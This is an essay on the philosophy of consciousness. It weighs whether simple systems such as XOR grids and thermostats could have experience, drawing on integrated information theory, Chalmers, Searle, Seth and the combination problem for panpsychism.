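In May 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published a blog post, *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*. He argued that, by the theory's own mathematics, networks of simple logic gates that do nothing intelligent could be more conscious than people by an arbitrarily large margin. Tononi agreed and suggested a simpler case, a flat grid of XOR gates, each of which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Under the theory, a large enough grid would be conscious even if every gate stayed off. Koch accepts such results too, according to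 SelfAwarePatterns' *integrated information theory* (2019).

In the later version, the amount of experience can be much larger when the same number of units are connected differently. The ring of six copying units has a Φ of 7.65, while six units connected as a lattice, with overlapping but different inputs, have a Φ of 11,452.

Tononi didn't think the grid counted against IIT, which uses the grid-like structure of much of the back of the cortex to explain why space feels extended. He asked Aaronson to consider staring at a blank wall, which is still an experience although little is going on in it. The theory predicts that quiet neurons contribute to experience as long as they could respond, and that disabled neurons don't. In one network of five units, disabling a unit cuts Φ from 22.26 to 3.35, while switching it off lowers Φ much less. Bishop had thought it absurd that removing an unused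 ability could affect what a robot experiences now, but Tononi treats this as a prediction to test in people.

IIT has done fairly well in other tests in people, where measures of brain complexity inspired by the theory can distinguish conscious from unconscious patients. It also offers an explanation for why the cerebellum seems to contribute nothing to experience despite having more neurons than the cortex, which is that the cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently. Albantakis notes that some researchers separate "weak" IIT, which looks for signs of integrated information in brains, from "strong" IIT, which is meant to apply to every physical system. The evidence from patients supports the weak version, but only the strong version implies that the grid is conscious.

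If a new thermometer agreed with every other thermometer indoors but read higher in ice than in a furnace, we would reject it, because we have other ways to tell that furnaces are hot. We have no independent way to measure consciousness, so intuition is one of the few checks on a theory applied beyond humans. It is a poor check on a silent grid, because we learned to recognise minds from creatures that move and make noise, and IIT implies that behaviour can mislead us.

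Intuition is even weaker evidence against a conscious photodiode, because the theory attributes so slight an experience to it that we would hardly expect to notice if it were absent. The grid is a harder case, since the theory implies that a big enough one would have a richer experience than any person. To accept that, we would need to be very confident in the step from the unity of experience to the measurement of φ, and the evidence from human brains doesn't yet justify that confidence.

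## What does a thermostat lack that a brain has?

In a section of his book called "What is it like to be a thermostat?", Chalmers wrote that anyone who finds the idea of a conscious thermostat crazy should explain why. Presumably, he reasoned, thermostats lack some property that experience obviously requires, but he couldn't see what it was. People who reject his speculation about information still need to answer this challenge.

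### From people down to thermostats

Chalmers reached his challenge by starting with people and working down to simpler systems. People can tell apart an enormous number of colours, sounds and smells, and their experience is rich to match. A mouse perceives through similar but much simpler patterns of information. Chalmers suspected that people who doubt that mice are conscious are often thinking of self-consciousness, which seeing doesn't require. He thought it natural to guess that whenever a mouse's visual system makes a distinction and uses it, the mouse's experience differs correspondingly.

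Chalmers then considered lizards, fish and slugs. If experience disappeared somewhere along this series while perception was still fairly complex, it would either go from rich to nothing in one step or thin out faster than perception did, leaving some animals with inner lives much poorer than their abilities suggested. He found both unlikely. If experience instead shrinks in step with perception, the simplest perceiver should have the simplest experience. A thermostat makes one or two distinctions and acts on them, so he thought it a natural place for experience to reach its minimum.

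Put the systems in order of complexity, from a person, s₀, down to a thermostat, sₙ. The argument then runs:

1. A person has experience: E(s₀) ≠ ∅.
2. No step down the series removes experience altogether: for every i < n, E(sᵢ) ≠ ∅ → E(sᵢ₊₁) ≠ ∅.
3. Therefore, a thermostat has experience: E(sₙ) ≠ ∅.

Arguments of this form are notoriously risky. Someone could argue in the same way that because removing one hair never makes a person bald, a person with no hair isn't bald. But Chalmers had a reason for going as far as the thermostat and not much further. A system with only one possible state distinguishes nothing and carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits of information. A cutoff for experience there would be less arbitrary than one at, say, 302 neurons, the number in a well-studied roundworm.

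The series is weakest below the slug, because Chalmers's two unattractive options arise only while perception is still fairly complex. A thermostat that registers cold without feeling it is much less strange than an animal that tells a hundred smells apart and experiences none of them, because the thermostat has hardly any abilities that we would expect experience to match. Chalmers said that he hadn't demonstrated that thermostats have experiences, only that this was perhaps as natural a possibility as any.

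Evidence from humans also casts doubt on the idea that experience varies with perception. In the masking experiments described earlier, people react to an arrow that they don't consciously see. During dreamless sleep, the brain adjusts breathing to the carbon dioxide in the blood, roughly as a thermostat adjusts heating to the temperature, while the sleeper apparently feels nothing. Chalmers accepted that most of the information processing in our heads seems to be unconscious. He answered that if all information comes with experience, this processing is conscious too, but the experience belongs to some other subject in the same head. His answer is consistent, but it undermines the evidence for the series, because we can't learn from people that experience varies with perception if we explain every mismatch by adding another subject.

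### Objections that apply to brains too

Chalmers also answered several reasons people might give for finding conscious thermostats absurd. One is that such a simple device has no room for experience, but nobody who examines a brain will find experience among its parts either. Another is that an engineer can build a thermostat without putting consciousness into it, but parents also produce a child's brain without adding consciousness separately. A third is that there is nobody inside a thermostat to have the experiences, but there is no little person inside a brain either. Chalmers thought it more accurate to say that experiences are associated with a thermostat than that the thermostat has them, just as we would normally say that a person has experiences, not that their brain does.

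A thermostat also isn't alive. Brains are alive, so Chalmers couldn't use them to answer this objection. He appealed instead to the silicon brain in his fading-qualia argument, which he thought would be conscious even though it arguably isn't alive. Someone who rejects that argument can say that a thermostat lacks experience because it isn't alive, or because it can't do something that only living things do.

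### Searle's answer

Searle rejected computational theories of mind. His own view, biological naturalism, is that specific brain processes cause consciousness, which is a feature of the brain. He thought consciousness was as biologically restricted as the secretion of bile.

In his March 1997 review, Searle used this view to answer Chalmers's challenge. We don't know how brains cause consciousness, he argued, but we know that they do, so anything else that causes it must have at least the minimum causal power that brains need to do so. He compared this to replacing his car's petrol engine with a diesel, which would need at least the same power output to drive the car as fast but needn't burn the same fuel. Similarly, an artificial brain needn't contain neurons, since silicon chips or vacuum tubes might do. But Searle wrote that the thermostat on his wall didn't have enough structure to be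 even a remote candidate for consciousness.

Searle granted that a conscious thermostat involves no contradiction, so he can't defend his claim that thermostats aren't conscious by appealing to what "conscious" means. The claim is empirical, and he needs evidence about brains and thermostats to support it.

Searle also argued that "thermostat" doesn't name a kind of physical object, since a bimetallic strip, expanding mercury or a person with a thermometer and a switch can all control a furnace. Thermostats therefore have no common mechanism that we could examine to learn what about them would cause consciousness. Of these examples, only the person contains anything that could cause it, because the person has a brain.

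This argument works against anyone who thinks that thermostats are conscious because of their material, but Chalmers thought that what matters is a pattern of causes and effects, which all three could share. Searle's artificial brains might not share a material either, since some could be made of silicon and others of vacuum tubes, yet he didn't conclude that there was nothing to look for in them. Even if thermostats as a class have nothing relevant in common, a particular thermostat might still be conscious.

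The person with the thermometer is a problem for Chalmers's unconstrained principle that all information comes with experience. The person's experience comes from having a brain and would go on much as before if someone else took over the furnace. The principle apparently implies that the switching comes with a second, tiny experience that the person knows nothing about.

### Is the answer circular?

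When Chalmers and Searle argued in print that May, Chalmers complained that the "causal powers" a system needs in order to be conscious turn out to be the powers to produce consciousness. He called this "true, but trivial and entirely unhelpful".

The diesel engine is a useful comparison because it has something that Searle's account lacks. An engineer can measure an engine's power on a test bench and then predict how fast the car will go. Write P(s) for a system's power to cause consciousness and P₀ for the minimum that is needed. Searle's principle is

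∀s (E(s) ≠ ∅ → P(s) ≥ P₀).

To conclude that a thermostat isn't conscious, we have to know that its P is below P₀. Nobody has an instrument for measuring P. If we can only determine a system's P by first finding out whether it is conscious, we can't use the principle to learn anything about thermostats.

Talking about unknown causal powers can still be useful. Saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has the power to do so explains nothing, but it does suggest examining opium, and chemists who did so isolated morphine. Searle wanted neuroscientists to start the same way, with synapses, ion channels and other parts of the brain's real mechanism. They might later discover more general principles that also apply outside biology. He pointed out that we can build artificial hearts, and saw no reason in principle why we couldn't build an artificial brain. But someone who knows only that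 opium has a power to cause sleep can't say which other plants lack it, and Searle had much the same problem showing that thermostats lack the brain's power to cause consciousness.

As evidence, Searle said that the only systems we know to be conscious are living ones with certain sorts of nervous systems. A patient loses consciousness when an anaesthetic or a blow to the head interferes with certain processes in the brain, and regains it when some of those processes start again. Thermostats, rocks and electrons have nothing like these processes.

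In the longer reply on his website, Chalmers agreed that we don't know thermostats to be conscious, but he denied that we therefore know them not to be. With K for "we know that" and t for a thermostat, Searle was entitled to

¬K(E(t) ≠ ∅),

but he needed

K(E(t) = ∅).

Chalmers thought this might be a reason to be agnostic about panpsychism, but not to reject it.

Searle could reply that we normally generalise from the cases we know. If everything we have found with one property also has another, we have some reason to expect the two to go together. But we find out that something is conscious mainly because it tells us, or because it resembles the people who do. A telephone survey can't show that everyone has a telephone, because it reaches only people who have one. Similarly, if we can recognise consciousness only in creatures with nervous systems like ours, we would fail to find a conscious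 thermostat even if one existed.

Anaesthesia is better evidence, because it lets us compare the same brain with and without consciousness. An anaesthetised brain is alive and contains a great deal of information, yet the patient usually remembers no experience afterwards. So the patient's experience seems to depend on something more specific than life or information. This fits Searle's view, but it fits equally well with Chalmers's suggestion that only some information comes with experience. Even the unconstrained principle is consistent with this, if any experiences under anaesthesia belong to subjects other than the patient. Anaesthesia is evidence about what experiences like the patient's require, and nobody thinks that thermostats have experiences like those.

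### Where biology might draw the line

Searle thought that some animal brains were conscious, but he didn't specify which animals or how much of a brain consciousness requires. A roundworm has 302 neurons, with synapses and ion channels. If that isn't enough for consciousness, the threshold lies somewhere between the worm and the mouse, and a small addition could take an animal across it. If it is enough, we can imagine removing the worm's neurons one at a time until a single cell remains. Searle could reasonably reply that science will eventually find the threshold, but a functionalist can give the same reply.

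Emphasising biology also tends to lower the limit on how simple a conscious creature can be. Chandaria and colleagues describe Block's 2025 "meat hypothesis", the idea that consciousness may depend on the biological mechanisms that carry out the brain's computations as well as on the computations themselves. The more weight we give to these mechanisms, the better the case for consciousness in simple animals such as worms, which have neurons but can't do much with them. Giving more weight to the roles that mental states play, rather than to what fills those roles, strengthens the case for conscious machines instead.

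The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, tries to explain why biology should matter. He uses "biological naturalism" slightly differently from Searle, for the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. With L(s) for "s is alive", this is

∀s (E(s) ≠ ∅ → L(s)).

Seth starts from predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the guesses when the signals don't match. He thinks the content of these guesses is what we consciously perceive. The brain also makes predictions about the inside of the body, mostly to control it. If the signals don't match the blood pressure it predicts, it can change the blood pressure until they do. Seth argues that these different purposes help explain why experiences differ. Visual experience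 presents objects in space because visual predictions are mainly for finding out what is there, while emotions feel good or bad because predictions about the body are mainly for keeping it alive.

A thermostat has a target and acts when the temperature departs from it, but Seth's account of self-regulation goes down to single cells. A living cell continually regenerates its own material and maintains the boundary between itself and its surroundings, which is called autopoiesis. A car factory, in contrast, doesn't produce itself. By this standard the thermostat is like the factory. It keeps the room warm, but if its metal strip corrodes, nothing in the device will make a new one.

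In a neuron, signalling and self-maintenance are hard to separate. Seth cites research suggesting that some neurons fire partly to prevent damaging chemicals from building up inside them. Nitric oxide carries signals between neurons by diffusing freely through their membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Seth uses such cases to question whether anyone could replace neurons with chips, as the fading-qualia argument imagines, without changing the brain's organisation. Chalmers could reply that his argument is about what would happen if someone did. Seth doubts that we can learn much about our world by imagining things that its laws may not allow.

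Seth's account gives Chalmers a non-circular answer, because biologists can establish that mice regenerate themselves and thermostats don't without first deciding which of them is conscious. It is less clear that experience requires self-maintenance. Seth suggests that the most basic experience may be a formless feeling of being alive, on which all others build. For Chalmers, it is closer to a bare difference, such as hot as opposed to cold. If Seth is right about human experience, that explains why so much of it concerns the body, but a system with no body to maintain might still have another kind of experience. Seth says that his case is not conclusive and may be entirely wrong.

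Seth also doesn't say where among living things consciousness begins. Bacteria regenerate themselves, and he discusses Nick Lane's proposal that the electrical potential across a bacterium's membrane is a physical basis for feeling. Lane also thinks that anaesthetics work by disrupting mitochondria, the descendants of bacteria that power our cells. If Lane is right, Searle's evidence from anaesthesia would be connected with metabolism. But Seth doesn't claim that all life is conscious. His only suggestion about what separates conscious organisms from the rest is that some forms of life may not need to integrate many kinds of signals from the body and the environment to survive. Integration comes in degrees, though. A bacterium steers by several chemicals at once, and even the ten-unit fire detector combined heat with smoke. Like workspace theorists, Seth would have to say how much integration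 is enough.

Seth's line between living and nonliving things has its critics too. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. Seth allows that a robot with energy needs could have a real, nonbiological way of regulating itself, though it wouldn't regenerate its parts. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, argues that the unexpected abilities of very minimal systems are one reason to think we won't find convincing limits on what kinds of material could be conscious. That may be right, but the evidence is about what these systems can do, and Seth insists that doing something intelligent is different from experiencing anything.

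### Accepting conscious thermostats

Chalmers was willing to accept that thermostats have experiences, and he tried to make the idea less shocking by separating experience from thought, intelligence and self-awareness. His thermostat has none of these. It has at most an unarticulated "flash" of experience, without any concepts. He thought that if a compact disc player has experiences, they probably amount to a flat structure of bits and nothing we would call a mind.

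He was more reluctant to call a rock conscious. A rock may contain many systems with experiences, but those experiences don't belong to the rock, any more than yours belong to your office. He thought a thermostat was different because we single it out as something that processes information, which gives it one standard set of states. This lends some force to Searle's earlier remark that something is a thermostat only to someone who can use it or interpret it as one. If the experience belongs to the thermostat because of how we classify it, then whether *the thermostat* is conscious depends partly on us, even if the experience itself doesn't.

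Chalmers also considered a weaker view, on which simple systems have only "protophenomenal" properties. These aren't experiences, but enough of them combined in the right way can make up experiences, somewhat as meaningless letters make up a meaningful word. A thermostat would contain ingredients of experience without having experiences, and experience could appear gradually as systems became more complex. This view requires us to believe in a class of properties that nobody understands.

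Some reductionists deny that there is any deep fact about where consciousness stops. They treat "conscious" like "chair", a word with both clear and borderline cases. A tree stump by a campfire is a chair for some purposes and not for others, and once we know its shape and who sits on it, there is nothing more to discover about whether it is a chair. On this view, once we know how a thermostat works, all that remains is to decide whether it is similar enough to us to be called conscious. One person could call it very slightly conscious and another unconscious without either being wrong about the thermostat.

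Treating the threshold as a matter of definition solves the problem for everyone, including Searle, but it is hard to reconcile with pain. If an animal in a trap is suffering, it doesn't stop suffering because we define the word differently. A reductionist can answer that what happens in the animal is a fact, and that we decide only what to call it and how much to care. That makes sense if experience is nothing more than physical processes. Chalmers can't say this, because he thinks experience is something more. Baldness can be indeterminate because it depends on definite facts about hair. Chalmers doesn't think more basic facts explain experience in this way, so he finds it much less plausible that a system could be neither definitely conscious nor definitely not.

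### How small experiences form a larger one

If electrons or cells have experiences, a panpsychist has to explain how these combine into a person's experience. William Seager named this the combination problem in 1995. Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, traces its most influential version to the psychologist William James. James imagined shuffling a hundred feelings and packing them as closely as possible. Each would remain separate and unchanged, and if a further feeling arose that belonged to the whole group, it would be a new fact. He also imagined twelve men who are each given one word of a sentence. However hard each man thinks of his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence.

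Chalmers turns this into an argument. Let S₁ to S₁₀₀ say that each of a hundred subjects exists, with its experiences, and let T say that some further subject exists. It seems possible for the hundred to exist alone:

◇(S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ … ∧ S₁₀₀ ∧ ¬T),

where ◇ means "it is possible that". If this holds for every group of subjects, then no collection of tiny subjects guarantees that there is a larger one. A panpsychist can deny that whatever seems possible really is. But many panpsychists rejected physicalism because a physical duplicate of a person without experience seemed possible, so they are badly placed to distrust the same kind of reasoning here.

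The character of the larger experience also poses problems. Physics has only a handful of basic properties, so there may be only a handful of basic kinds of experience, yet people experience a huge range of colours, sounds and tastes. A patch of red looks smooth and uniform, but the brain activity behind it consists of countless separate events. Chalmers thinks a satisfactory solution must address all these problems, and he reports that no proposal has gained much support.

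The combination problem is worst for constitutive panpsychists, who think that facts about human experience consist in facts about smaller experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a party, which consists in people dancing and drinking. Emergentist panpsychists say instead that the small experiences cause a new, larger one. James allowed for this when he wrote that a "curious physical law" might create the hundred-and-first feeling. But emergentists then need a law that says when a new subject appears, and so does someone who thinks that only brains are conscious, so it is less clear what emergentists gain by attributing experience to electrons.

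Chalmers's information principle largely avoids the problem of combining subjects because it attaches an experience directly to each information space. Your experience therefore needn't be the sum of the experiences in your neurons. But the principle also implies that one head contains many slightly different subjects, which troubled Chalmers more than conscious thermostats did.

These problems are a better reason to doubt panpsychism than Searle's charge that it is absurd. They count against conscious thermostats only indirectly, by weakening theories that imply thermostats are conscious. A thermostat could have its flash of experience even if such flashes never combined into a larger experience.

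### How much does the absurdity count?

To see what the intuition of absurdity is worth, we can ask how likely people would be to have it if thermostats were conscious and if they weren't. Let C be the claim that thermostats have some faint experience, and let A be the fact that most people find this absurd. By Bayes's theorem,

P(C|A) / P(¬C|A) = [P(C) / P(¬C)] × [P(A|C) / P(A|¬C)].

The final ratio, P(A|C) / P(A|¬C), is close to 1. A thermostat with a faint experience would presumably look and behave like one without it, so people would react to both in the same way. Seth cites evidence that we attribute emotions more readily to things with faces, and he thinks we are also too quick to associate consciousness with language and intelligence. Thermostats have no faces and can't talk, so we would find the idea absurd even if it were true. Someone who gave C a probability of 1% before considering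 this intuition should still give it about 1% afterwards.

Our impressions of whether something has a mind may also persist when we know they are wrong. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines look different in length even to someone who knows they are equal. Seth expects that some machines will likewise seem conscious even to people who firmly believe they aren't. If a false impression that something has a mind can persist like this, perhaps a false impression that it lacks one can too.

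Chalmers remarked that nobody would have expected a hunk of grey matter to produce vivid experiences. Searle replied that arguments about plausibility are irrelevant to the brute facts of biology. By the same standard, it doesn't matter how implausible a conscious thermostat sounds, so Searle has to rely on what we know about brains.

None of this makes conscious thermostats likely. The 1% was only an example, and someone could reasonably start with a much lower probability, since we can explain everything a thermostat does without mentioning experience. Chalmers would start higher, because he expects a fundamental property to be widespread. The fact that conscious thermostats seem absurd to us can't settle that disagreement, because they would seem absurd whether or not thermostats were conscious.

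A stronger argument against rocks having human minds doesn't depend on intuition. Suppose every rock had every possible human mind, as Putnam's theorem seemed to imply for functionalists. Then nearly all the subjects with experiences just like yours would be in rocks, and most of what they seemed to see around them wouldn't exist. You would have little reason to trust your senses, even as evidence that there are rocks. A faint flash of experience in a thermostat gives you no such reason to doubt what you see.
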